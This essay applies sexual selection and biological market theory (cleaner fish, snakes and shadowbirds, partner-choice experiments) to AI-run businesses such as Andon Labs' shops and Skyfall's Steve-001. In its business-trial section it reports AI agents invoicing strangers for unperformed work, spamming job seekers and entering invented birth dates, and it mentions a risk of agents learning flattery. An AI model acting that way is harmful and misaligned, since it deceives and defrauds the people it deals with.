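# Partner choice and biological markets as analogues of sexual selection among AI-run firms

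## Mate choice, partner choice and companies run by AI

Sexual selection is the evolutionary process by which some members of a species leave more offspring than others because they do better at getting mates. It works partly through mate choice. Peahens choose among peacocks, and over many generations their preferences have given peacocks a heavy, conspicuous train with no evident use for survival. Animals also choose partners for other purposes, such as feeding or defence, and people do the same when they choose which companies to buy from, invest in or work with. Since 2025, a few small businesses have had AI systems making their everyday decisions. If such businesses multiply and compete, could people's choices among them preserve generosity, play or beauty, as peahens' choices preserved the peacock's train, even where the trait otherwise puts the firm at a disadvantage?

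### Sexual selection

The peacock's tail, now the standard example of sexual selection, was at first a problem for Charles Darwin. Natural selection, as he first set it out, explained traits that help an animal survive, and the tail looked like a hindrance. In 1860 he wrote that the sight of one of its feathers made him sick. He proposed sexual selection as the explanation in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Ryan (2023) explains in *Sexual Selection and the Animal’s Mating Mind* that evolution by sexual selection needs the same three things as evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must do better than others, and offspring must inherit the difference. In sexual selection, doing better means mating more rather than surviving longer.

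Darwin thought this could happen through contest, in which males fight for access to females and evolve weapons, or through mate choice, in which one sex selects partners by their traits and the other evolves ornaments. His contemporaries readily accepted contest, but many, including Alfred Russel Wallace, resisted mate choice. They doubted that female animals decided who mated, and they found Darwin's explanation that females had a sense of beauty unconvincing. Biologists mostly neglected the idea for a century.

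Interest in mate choice revived in 1972, when the biologist Robert Trivers revisited Angus Bateman's 1948 finding that extra matings raised the reproductive success of male fruit flies more than that of females. Trivers attributed the difference to investment. A female puts more into each egg than a male puts into his sperm, so she has more to lose from a bad match and more reason to choose carefully, while males compete to be chosen. The pattern has exceptions, such as species in which both sexes display, including humans, but a later meta-analysis across many mating systems upheld it.

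Ryan studies the túngara frog of the American tropics, in which biologists can observe both a mating preference and the danger it creates. A male calls with a whine, to which he can add up to seven short notes called chucks. Adding one chuck makes him about five times as attractive to both females and a frog-eating bat. All males can produce chucks, but they add them only when rivals are calling. The females' preference thus maintains a trait that bat predation alone would tend to eliminate.

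Female preference can exaggerate the call only so far. In one experiment, females chose between two loudspeakers playing the same whine with different numbers of chucks. The ratio between the two numbers explained 84 percent of the variation in how strongly females preferred the longer call, while the difference explained 12 percent. A sixth chuck therefore adds much less to a call's appeal than a second. Ryan concludes that the more elaborate a male's trait already is, the more he must outdo his rivals to seem any better, which slows exaggeration even without predators.

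### Why mate preferences evolve

Choosing takes time and exposes the chooser to danger, so a preference needs explaining as much as an ornament does. Biologists usually give four explanations, and more than one may apply to the same preference.

The least disputed explanation for mate choice is direct benefit, meaning that the chooser gets something for itself, such as food, a good territory, protection or help with the young. Among northern cardinals, for instance, males with brighter red plumage seem to feed their chicks more often, which leaves the mother with less to do.

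An ornament can also indicate quality that the chooser cannot inspect. The reasoning is that only an animal in good condition can bear the burden of a fine display. When researchers infected male red junglefowl with a parasitic roundworm, the birds' ornaments developed less well and hens preferred uninfected males. If the display indicates good genes, the chooser benefits indirectly, through its offspring. Ryan accepts the logic but notes that estimates of how much this matters in nature are fairly small.

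Runaway selection, which Ronald Fisher proposed in 1915 and developed in a 1930 book, does not require the preferred trait to signal any hidden quality. If some females like long tails, their offspring tend to inherit both the father's tail and the mother's taste, so the two spread together. As the taste becomes more common, a long tail brings more matings, and each round strengthens the next until the tail becomes too great a burden. In an experiment, female long-tailed widowbirds preferred males with artificially lengthened tails, which fits Fisher's account but does not prove it. The mathematics of the process depends on offspring inheriting both the trait and the taste, and customers and companies have no obvious equivalent.

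Finally, a preference may predate the trait and have nothing to do with mating, which is called sensory bias. Guppies of both sexes in Trinidad approach orange objects, probably because orange fruit that falls into their streams is a good and rare food. Males with large orange spots benefit from this attraction. Male great bowerbirds arrange the stones and shells on their display courts by size, which distorts the perspective and, on one interpretation, makes the displaying male look bigger to a watching female, who need not benefit from the illusion.

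### From mates to partners

Mate choice is one form of partner choice, which means picking, keeping or leaving a partner for any joint activity according to what that partner offers. In partner control, an animal instead stays with its partner and changes that partner's behaviour, for example by punishing it. A shareholder in a badly run company can exercise partner choice by selling the shares, or partner control by keeping them and voting to replace the board. Partner choice can alter a whole population of partners even if no chooser tries to reform any of them, but it requires other partners to be available. Biologists use the term "biological markets" for exchanges in which at least one side can choose among partners.

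The biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard treated mate choice as part of a still wider process, which she called social selection. In papers published in 1979 and 1983, she argued that animals compete socially for many things besides mates, including food, rank and parental care, and that success in these contests can drive the evolution of traits as showy as a peacock's tail. Social selection is natural selection that arises from the behaviour of others, and sexual selection is the case in which animals compete for mates.

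Parental preference can apparently maintain an ornament much as a mate's preference can. American coot chicks, for example, hatch with bright orange plumes. In an experiment published in 1994, Bruce Lyon and colleagues trimmed the orange tips from half the chicks in a brood, and the parents then favoured the untrimmed chicks when handing out food.

Some explanations for mate preferences carry over to companies better than others. Direct benefits, visible signs of a partner's reliability and biases in the chooser's senses can all shape a preference even when chooser and chosen don't have offspring together. Bees, for example, have influenced the colour and scent of flowers. Good genes and Fisher's runaway do depend on offspring, so they apply less readily to customers, whose choice of a company is more like a bee's choice of a flower than a peahen's choice of a mate.

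### What selection among firms requires

The three requirements Ryan lists for animals have counterparts in business. Firms must differ in some trait, such as how readily they give refunds. That trait must bring some firms more revenue or capital than others. Other firms must then copy the trait, since companies do not pass traits on by reproducing.

Copying is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suppose customers flock to a café because it gives away coffee. The café does well, but if it closes, the free coffee ends too, unless the owner has opened branches or rivals have started doing the same. Growth can partly substitute for copying, because a chain that triples in size brings its habits to many more people even if no rival imitates it.

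AI could make copying far more exact than it is between human-run companies. A good manager's habits are hard to transfer, but an owner can put the same AI model, with the same instructions, in charge of a hundred shops. Unlike peacocks, all hundred shops can also change their behavior overnight if a developer updates the model, whatever their customers would have chosen.

### AI-run firms in late 2026

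From here on, an AI-run firm means a business in which AI systems make the everyday decisions, whoever owns it. These systems are usually AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, a browser and a bank card to take long series of actions without a person directing each one.

The longest-running examples come from Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety. In 2025 it put an AI-operated vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the early agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, a kind of generosity, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff kept intervening. By the end of 2025 the best models could run the machines profitably, according to *Andon Labs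 が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account. It attributes the change to better models, without giving customers' choices a role.

Shops have proved harder. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, but Luna can dismiss them. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026).

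Andon Market already tries to attract customers with traits they might find appealing. Its website offers visitors free coffee and promises, in words attributed to Luna as "Owner", "the most human kind of store". *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, concedes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that this curiosity will not sustain a three-year lease. The post also says the human staff provide a warmth that a kiosk screen cannot. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* described a shop that had contented employees but was losing money.

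The company's café in Stockholm has fared no better. Andon Labs told its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, to make a profit and to be friendly and easygoing. Within about a month of opening in mid-April, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money went on setting up, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves and on canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Most customers have chosen to go elsewhere. The café has stayed open despite its losses because it is an experiment with a backer.

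Skyfall AI, another start-up, buys existing businesses. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and let its AI run areas including pricing, marketing, customer support and finance (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). On 9 November it launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that now runs three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7 percent at one business and is still 3 percent below its level at purchase at another. The third is too new to judge.

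These are the company's own figures. Skyfall AI dates the large increase to "the last quarter" and says Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. It presents the slightly smaller business as a recovery because revenue there had fallen for five years and has now steadied.

Human owners still set each business's goals and make the decisions that Skyfall calls business-critical. They also write rules, and the software checks every proposed action against them. Depending on the result, Steve acts, acts and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or stops. For example, an owner might let Steve grant refunds of up to $30 and reserve larger ones for a person. The generosity a customer receives is then partly the owner's, and repeat business rewards the owner's rule as well as the AI. Skyfall nonetheless advertises for founders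 who want their products to run "100% autonomously".

Steve's handling of customer emails meets all three requirements for selection on a small scale. Steve tried different versions, compared how they performed, and wrote the best performers into its instructions for later emails. This keeps whatever gets results, which could be a clearer message or just a more insistent one, without anyone having to decide what kind of email customers ought to like. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups that would run on the same system. Habits that Steve learned from one set of customers could then spread to businesses whose customers had no part in selecting those habits.

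Others are trying the same model. Rocketable, a company listed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, is looking for software products with annual profits of $250,000 to $600,000. It plans to run them with teams of AI agents instead of employees.

The newest evidence comes from businesses that AI systems devised themselves. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five businesses, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each had $1,000 and 77 hours, starting on 30 November 2026. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing.

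| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Customers overwhelmingly chose Claude's businesses, but GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by profit because it spent little, even though it sold nothing. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. The test was small, with five businesses per model trading for three days, but it suggests that firms can differ in honesty as well as sales depending on which model runs them. Customers would rarely see the difference in honesty, because every sale came through Google Ads and an advertisement doesn't show how the seller filled in its forms.

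An earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went worse. Seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One had invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and another had collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and bombarded them with messages. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid.

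As of December 2026, AI-run firms differ from one another and their owners have begun to copy what works, but backers' money still keeps many of them open whether or not they attract customers. There are three main views of what would happen if these firms' survival depended on whether partners chose them. The first is that choosers would preserve the traits they find attractive, because firms with those traits win more customers, investment and allies. The second is that competition would remove such traits anyway, because they cost money and a rival without them can charge less or grow faster. The third is that partners would keep choosing, but the preferences behind their choices would stop being human as AI systems take over the buying or AI sellers change what people want.

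## How biological markets reward traits that partners prefer

The view that choosers would preserve attractive traits in AI-run firms assumes that one side's choices can change the other side's traits even when the two never have offspring together. Biologists have a theory of when this happens. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, likened animals that exchange food, shelter or protection to buyers and sellers in a human market. They asked how far one side's preferences could push the other to evolve traits that would be only a disadvantage outside the partnership.

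### Outbidding

A biological market usually has two classes of traders, each with something the other wants. The caterpillars of some blue butterflies, for example, secrete a sugary liquid that ants drink, and the ants protect them from predators. Noë and Hammerstein call such goods and services commodities. Often one class is in shorter supply. Its members will find a partner in any case, so they can be choosy, while members of the more common class have to compete for them. If nobody can take the commodity by force or chase rivals away, they can compete only by offering more.

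The exchange rate is the amount each side gives for what it gets, and it should move with supply and demand. In one experiment, caterpillars kept singly secreted more when the number of attending ants rose from one to two, but cut back when there were many. Male scorpionflies court females with insect prey, and females reject males with small prey when many males are offering but accept anything when few are. Which sex chooses can also change. Male Mormon crickets give their mates a large, nutritious packet along with the sperm. When the crickets are sparse, many males have a packet ready and females choose among them, but when they are crowded, few males can produce one, and those few choose among the females.

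Earlier theories of cooperation paid little attention to where partners come from. Most used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players meet repeatedly and each is tempted to take the other's help without returning it. The players cannot switch partners, so the problem is how to stop a partner from cheating. A trader in a biological market can also compare its partner's offer with what others would give. Its outside option is whatever it could get by leaving.

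Noë and Hammerstein illustrate the difference with two invented animals. A snake, the "boa constructor", builds a nest in the desert and guards it against egg thieves, but the sun overheats her eggs. A "shadowbird" can lay in the same nest and shade all the eggs with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive if she is alone, four if the bird has a short tail and six if it has a long one. The bird can breed only under the snake's protection. She would then have six eggs, but growing a short tail reduces that to five and growing a long one reduces it to three. She grows her tail before the snake decides whether to accept her, and cannot change it that season.

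If only one bird applies, the snake does better by accepting her whatever her tail, so the bird grows a short one. The snake's preference for long tails has no effect. If two birds apply for the one place, the snake takes the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails match. The birds' average results, in eggs, then depend on what both of them do:

| The two birds' tails | Short-tailed bird | Long-tailed bird | Snake |
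|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 2 | – | 4 |
| One of each | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Both long | – | 0 | 6 |

A bird gains by growing a long tail whatever her rival does. She gets 3 rather than 2 against a short-tailed rival, and 0 rather than −1 against a long-tailed one. Both birds therefore grow long tails and, on average, end up with nothing. The snake has gained two eggs, and the birds have lost four between them. The snake's tastes are the same as before, and the only change is a second applicant. A customer who likes generous firms but has only one to buy from is like the snake with a single bird.

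In a larger market, one surplus bidder is not enough to push offers up. Suppose a partnership is worth *x* to a bidder, a low offer costs *c*<sub>l</sub> and a high offer costs *c*<sub>h</sub>. Low offers stop being stable once the ratio of bidders to choosers exceeds roughly (*x* − *c*<sub>l</sub>)/(*x* − *c*<sub>h</sub>). With a value of 6 and costs of 1 and 3, that is five bidders for every three choosers. Below that ratio, most low bidders still find a partner and keep more of what they earn, so raising an offer lowers a bidder's expected return. The calculation assumes that choosers can compare offers with little effort. Where comparing takes a lot of effort, a market can settle into low offers and low standards even with a large surplus of bidders.

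Outbidding can also slow itself down, because a more generous trait can take longer to supply and so become less common on the market. Male bushcrickets, like Mormon crickets, give females a nutritious packet, and choosy females favour larger ones. Larger packets take longer to make, so as packets grow, fewer males have one ready at any moment and females have fewer males to choose from.

### What the theory leaves out

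Noë and Hammerstein assumed that no trader could seize the commodity or drive off its rivals. They also ignored cheating after the deal, because they wanted to study the effect of choice alone. In *Biological trade and markets*, Hammerstein and Noë (2016) concede that theft and robbery are part of many real markets, and that thieves mostly take goods the market has made valuable. They would like future models to include parasites alongside honest traders.

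The theory also differs from the textbook economic model of markets. Bowles and Hammerstein, in *Does Market Theory Apply to Biology?*, point out that textbook traders calculate skilfully how to pursue their interests, while an animal needs only inherited behaviour that worked for its ancestors. Textbook models also derive a price without describing who meets whom or what the traders know. The largest difference is that textbook traders sign complete contracts, which someone enforces at no cost. Animals have no courts, so a deal lasts only while each side does better by keeping it.

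Without contracts, the scarcer side of a market does not always get a better deal. Male fruit flies supply far more sperm than females need, so females should be able to demand food or childcare as well, but they get only sperm. The males' seminal fluid also contains a toxic protein that shortens the female's life and increases the number of her offspring that the male fathers. Hammerstein and Noë argue that female choice could in principle make males less toxic, but only if females could test the fluid before mating.

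Partner choice can still sustain cooperation without a contract, and without the chooser understanding the arrangement, when the chooser can detect poor performance. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses luminous bacteria, whose light hides its silhouette from animals below. Each young squid takes in its bacteria from the sea, and its defences keep out most other species. The squid then senses the bacteria's light and somehow gets rid of those that stay dark.

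A customer can use the courts to enforce a company's written refund policy, but nobody can enforce warmth or playfulness. For traits like these, biological markets are a closer comparison than textbook markets. The fruit flies show a weakness of biological markets, which is that choosers can't reward traits they can't detect.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

Some of the most detailed evidence on biological markets comes from coral reefs. The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small fish that eats parasites from the skin, gills and mouths of other fish, called clients. Each cleaner keeps to a station of a few cubic metres and may have more than 2,000 interactions a day. Some clients, called residents, have small territories with access to only one station. Others range widely and can visit several. Biologists call these clients choosy because they have a choice of stations.

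Observations from the Egyptian Red Sea, brought together in *Biological Markets* (Bshary and Noë, 2003), show that cleaners strongly favour choosy clients over residents. Cleaners left a resident for a choosy client 51 times, but left a choosy client for a resident only once. When one of each sought cleaning at the same moment, the cleaner served the choosy client first in 65 of 66 cases. Larger fish carry more parasites and so offer more food, but size does not explain this preference, because the choosy client was the smaller of the two on 33 of these occasions.

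A cleaner loses little by making a resident wait, because the resident has nowhere else to go, but choosy clients do leave. Researchers followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish, a choosy species, for up to two hours each. The typical parrotfish returned to the same station for its next cleaning 60 percent of the time if the cleaner had served it, and never if the cleaner had ignored it in favour of another client.

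Choosy clients might still have provided better food in a way observers missed, perhaps by picking up more parasites as they travel. Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force in the payoff*, removed that possibility by replacing the clients with plastic plates. They offered each of 12 cleaners two plates, each carrying the same tiny amount of prawn. One plate was twice as tall as the other so the fish could tell them apart, and the experimenters moved both with levers.

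In the first experiment, the "resident" plate stayed until the cleaner finished with it, whereas the "choosy" plate disappeared if the cleaner began with the other one. A cleaner could therefore eat from both only by starting with the choosy plate. The cleaners had no clear preference over the first five trials, but over the next five, 10 of the 12 usually started with the choosy plate. The experimenters then swapped the plates' behaviour. After another five trials without a clear preference, 11 of the 12 cleaners favoured the plate that was now choosy. A second experiment, in which both plates left if the cleaner ignored them, gave a similar result. Only the resident plate came back, as residents on the reef tend to do.

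The food was identical, so the risk of losing a partner was enough to make the cleaners serve that partner better. The cleaners need not have understood this. Bshary and Grutter note that a very simple rule would have worked, such as avoiding whichever plate they had emptied last. An AI agent that keeps doing whatever gets results, as Skyfall's Steve does with its customer emails, could likewise learn to favour the customers most likely to leave, without anyone intending it.

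Good service depends on what the cleaner eats as well as on whether the client is served first. Cleaners prefer a client's mucus, which protects its skin, to its parasites. A client jolts visibly when it loses mucus, so biologists count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat. Choosy clients respond by leaving. After a bite, the parrotfish went to a different station next time in about 90 percent of cases. Market theory predicts that cleaners should bite residents more than choosy clients, since residents cannot switch stations.

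Among clients of similar size, however, residents and choosy clients jolted about equally often. Residents make up for their lack of choice by chasing the cleaner after more than 60 percent of bites, and the cleaner typically does not bite them the next time they meet. Cleaners are most careful with predators. About 15 percent of client species hunt fish the size of a cleaner, and these clients hardly ever jolt, whether or not they have another station to visit. Having a choice of cleaners therefore gets a client served sooner, but being able to eat the cleaner protects it better from bites. Customers cannot make a comparable threat against a firm, although courts and regulators can close one.

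Partner choice seems to discourage cleaners from biting when other clients are watching. Clients that had seen a peaceful cleaning almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them, but those that had seen a conflict typically did so only 15 percent of the time. Cleaners bit less when choosy clients were looking on, while resident onlookers made no significant difference. For choice to discourage biting, clients must also be able to leave. In two choosy species, fish that arrived in large schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds of cleaning, compared with about 5 when they came alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays until the others go, even if the cleaner bites it. People who use a service because all their friends do may be similarly slow to leave.

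The results of a direct test of supply and demand did not match the prediction of simple market theory. Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2022, *Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand*) removed 31 cleaners, nearly half the population, from an Australian reef and left a nearby reef alone. With more clients for each remaining cleaner, the cleaners should have been able to get away with more bites. A month later they were visiting large clients more often, but neither clients' jolts in response to bites nor the other measures of service had changed. The researchers watched fewer than 25 cleaners on each reef, so they could have missed a modest effect.

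Their mathematical model also suggests why service might not get worse when cleaners are scarce. Each cleaner then has plenty to eat, so it gains less from another mouthful of mucus. But clients with many parasites put up with more bites. Service can get better, get worse or stay the same, depending on which effect is stronger.

Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, have since tested whether cleaners treat clients differently after eating. In three laboratory experiments with real clients, cleaners that had just eaten were more cooperative than hungry ones. When given a choice on plates between a favourite food and a less favoured one, full cleaners held back from the favourite only if the temptation was weak. A supplier can therefore provide good service because it is comfortable as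 well as because it fears losing business, so it is risky to infer that customers' choices made a generous firm generous.

Being a valuable customer does not always help a client. In their review *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*, Bshary and Noë report that clients with especially nutritious mucus suffer more bites, even though many of them could go elsewhere. Bshary and Noë disagree about whether a bite is cheating. Bshary says it is, because it benefits the cleaner and harms the client. Noë sees it as part of what the client gives in exchange for being cleaned. In Noë's view, a cleaner will take as much as it can, up to the point where the client would do better elsewhere.

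### Grooming prices and dull feathers

Markets also form within a species. Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, but a mother expects grooming first. The biologists Peter Henzi and Louise Barrett predicted that females would have to groom for longer when the group had fewer infants. Bshary and Noë (2003) recount that they did, whether the mother ranked above or below the visitor. But rank also affected how much grooming the mother received, and Henzi and Barrett concluded that market theory has to allow for dominance before it can fully apply to primates.

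An experiment with wild vervet monkeys shows more directly that competition changes how much an individual receives for a service. Researchers made a low-ranking female the only monkey who could provide her group with food, and the others groomed her more. Hammerstein and Noë report that this benefit shrank considerably once the researchers enabled a second female to provide food too, even though the first was still providing the same service.

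Grooming can change from day to day, but partner choice may also have altered how some animals look. Male lazuli buntings, a North American songbird, vary widely in their first breeding season, from dull brown to almost the full blue of an adult. Older males attack bright yearlings but often let dull ones settle beside them in good habitat, where a dull male can attract a mate. DNA tests have confirmed that the older male fathers some of her chicks, which the young male helps to raise. Both males gain, since the young one might otherwise have had no good place to breed.

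Females prefer bright males, so dull plumage puts a young male at a disadvantage in mate choice. It also commits him to his junior role, because he cannot grow new feathers until the next moult. The older males' choice of neighbours still gives yearlings a reason to stay dull. Noë and Hammerstein had proposed the same explanation for the dull plumage of young purple martins. But most of the clustered nest holes that male martins control are now in boxes put up by people, which are probably too recent to have shaped the birds' plumage. The buntings offer a similar case in a natural setting.

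Partner choice can reward an unthreatening appearance as readily as it rewards beauty. Choosers have helped shape both the peacock's train and the yearling bunting's brown feathers, but older buntings favour partners that pose no threat. People choosing among AI-run firms might also have reasons to prefer one that looks modest or limited in what it can do.

### When choosiness and cooperation evolve together

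In the cases so far, the theory takes the choosers' standards as given. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, let the standards evolve too. Each individual in their simulated population inherits two numbers, which MindBlog's *Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008) describes as *x*, how cooperative the individual is, and *y*, the least cooperation it will accept from a partner. Neither number changes during its life, so a stingy individual cannot become more cooperative when it meets a demanding partner.

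The simulation runs in rounds. Individuals pair up, and each receives a payoff that depends on the effort of both. Each individual does best when its partner does most of the work. Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation* that the two can then stay together for another round, or either can end the partnership, in which case both get new partners at random. Finding a new partner reduces an individual's total payoff, so individuals whose partners keep leaving face repeated losses.

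A small example with made-up figures shows how an acceptance threshold arises. Suppose half the available partners give 2 units of help per round and half give 6, so a new partner gives 4 on average. Changing partners uses up 3 units. An individual with ten rounds left will receive 20 units if it stays with a partner who gives 2. If it leaves and keeps whoever comes next, it can expect 4 × 10 − 3 = 37 units, or 3.7 per round. This is its outside option, so it should accept any partner who gives more than 3.7 per round and leave any who gives less.

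This calculation depends heavily on how much time remains. With one round left, leaving would bring only 4 − 3 = 1, so even the partner who gives 2 is worth keeping. Professor McNamara makes the general point in Lab News' *Want to keep your partner?* that looking for someone better is worthwhile only when better partners exist and enough time remains to benefit from them. Simulated individuals that happen to inherit a beneficial threshold leave more offspring, without doing any arithmetic themselves.

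Partner choice also changes how much it benefits an individual to give. Say a giver loses half a unit for each unit of help it provides, and most of the population leaves partners that give less than 3.7 per round. An individual that gives 2 keeps losing its partners, and loses 3 units each time. If it gave 4, it would keep them and lose only 1 extra unit per round. Selection therefore favours more generous individuals, and as they spread, the average newcomer gives more. If that average rises to 5, the outside option over ten rounds rises to 4.7 per round, and partners start leaving individuals that give 4. Choosiness and cooperativeness keep increasing each other until individuals would lose more by giving extra help than they would gain.

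This escalation needs individuals to differ. If everyone gave exactly 4, switching partners would waste 3 units without bringing a better partner. Choosy individuals would have no advantage, and a mutant that gave less would keep its partners. McNamara and colleagues found that the level of cooperation depends strongly on how much variation mutation and similar processes maintain. A steady supply of stingy individuals keeps choosiness worthwhile, which keeps the rest generous.

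The result implies that if copies of the same AI model, with the same instructions, ran every café in a city, customers would gain nothing by switching cafés and could not punish a gradual decline in all of them. Variation among firms may therefore matter as much as how well customers choose. An important difference from a consumer market is that each individual in the simulation both chooses and is chosen, whereas a customer can demand generosity from a café without having to be generous in return.

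### People who compete to be generous

Competitive altruism occurs when individuals try to be more generous than others in order to be chosen as partners. Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, asked people to choose between benefiting themselves and benefiting their group. When contributions were public, the most generous members gained the highest status, and others most often wanted them as partners. This shows that generosity attracts partners, but not whether people give more in order to attract them.

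Barclay and Willer (2007) tested that directly in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024), which reports similar competition in chimpanzees, describes their design. Two adults each decided how much to donate, from nothing to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations. One of the two then played with a third person. In two versions, chance decided which one, and the third person knew what each had donated in one version but not in the other. In another version, the third person knew what each had donated and could choose between them.

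Barclay and Willer found that people gave more when a third person could choose between the players as partners than when that person only knew how much each had given. Third persons tended to choose the more generous player. Being watched can make people more generous by itself, and the comparison separates that effect from the effect of partner choice. People also became more sceptical of generosity when a player had more to gain by faking it.

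Fairness can matter more than wealth when people choose a partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. When two potential partners were equally fair, choosers usually preferred the richer one. Between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one, they gave priority to fairness, especially if wealth was liable to change, which would make fairness a better guide to how much a partner would share in future.

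People choosing partners often have to rely on what others tell them, much as customers rely on reviews. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants alternated between contributing to a common fund and gossiping about one another. They cooperated more when they had a chance of being selected as partners. Cooperators also sent more honest messages than people who contributed little, so partner choice made the gossip more reliable.

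Partner choice has not increased generosity in every experiment. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* (2022), participants could spend money on helping or punishing others. They spent about as much when observers could only watch as when observers could also choose them as partners. The paper suggests that this differs from Barclay and Willer's result because players chosen in the earlier experiment received new money to play with, whereas in the later one the new partner could send them nothing. If that explanation is right, people compete to be generous only when being chosen is valuable enough. For an AI-run firm, that value depends on how much of its income comes from customers. The Stockholm café's backer has kept it open through months of losses, so losing customers has posed little threat to it.

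## The case that choosy customers, investors and allies would keep AI firms attractive to people

In Barclay and Willer's experiment, the chance of being chosen made people more generous during a game. Nesse (2007), in *Runaway social selection for displays of partner value and altruism*, proposed that the same kind of competition, over many generations, could have shaped human character. Biologists could already explain much of human cooperation, since people help relatives, who share their genes, and those who are likely to return the favour. These explanations account less well for someone who nurses a dying friend.

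Nesse argues that people want partners who have something valuable to offer and who give it to close partners in particular. People who visibly have these qualities get better partners, and so do better in life. Selection then favours traits that make someone attractive as a partner, including altruism, empathy and moral capacities, even if those traits have some disadvantages. Nesse thinks such traits can become extreme enough to harm a person's survival, wealth or mental health.

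In *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality* (2016), Nesse points out that self-interested choices of partner are enough to favour helpful traits, without kinship, repayment or competition between groups. The preference and the trait might also strengthen each other, as in Fisher's runaway selection, but the basic argument doesn't depend on that. Nesse's argument is a hypothesis about the distant past, so it shows only that partner choice could have produced moral traits.

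Applied to AI-run firms, the argument is hopeful because it requires little of people. Customers would have to prefer firms that treat them well and be able to leave firms that don't, but they would not have to reward virtue.

### Customers, investors and allies

Customers, who supply a firm's revenue, mostly choose a product at a price, but part of what they pay for is how the firm treats them. For example, they may care whether it refunds a faulty lamp without an argument or whether its café is a pleasant place to sit. They can see these things or read about them in reviews. People seem to care about manner in artificial partners too. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports experiments in which people played alongside AI agents. Their preferences among the agents depended on how warm and competent each one seemed, as well as on how well it performed.

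A trait that customers reward can spread as the firms that have it grow, rivals copy it, and AI developers notice what sells. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that consumers' preferences could affect which types of agents companies build and deploy.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a simple version of this copying. Language-model agents earned or lost money by answering arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent and gave it an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. One market rewarded accuracy and another rewarded short answers. The researchers designed the task to show that traits correlated with the rewarded one evolve along with it, and they warn that such side effects may be hard to predict in general. For example, if customers rewarded friendliness, owners who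 copied the friendliest AI manager might also copy a habit of flattery.

Investors supply capital, which affects how quickly a firm's habits spread. Most choose firms for their expected returns, so generosity matters to them if it keeps customers and steadies revenue. They can see more than customers, including the accounts, the complaints and, if the owner agrees, the AI's instructions and a record of its actions. They can also copy a trait quickly by paying to install one shop's AI manager in twenty others.

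Some investors accept lower returns from firms they approve of, which could support a trait that customers only partly pay for. Investors who want only returns have no separate preference for generosity or beauty, so their money reinforces whatever traits customers already reward, including any they reward by mistake.

Allies are the suppliers, landlords, distributors and other organisations that a business works with. They give a firm contracts and a good reputation, which helps it win more contracts. They want partners that pay on time and behave reasonably when something goes wrong, and they learn which firms do so from working with them for months and from one another. They can also spread a trait by writing it into contracts. For example, a large retailer could require all its AI-run suppliers to honour the same returns policy.

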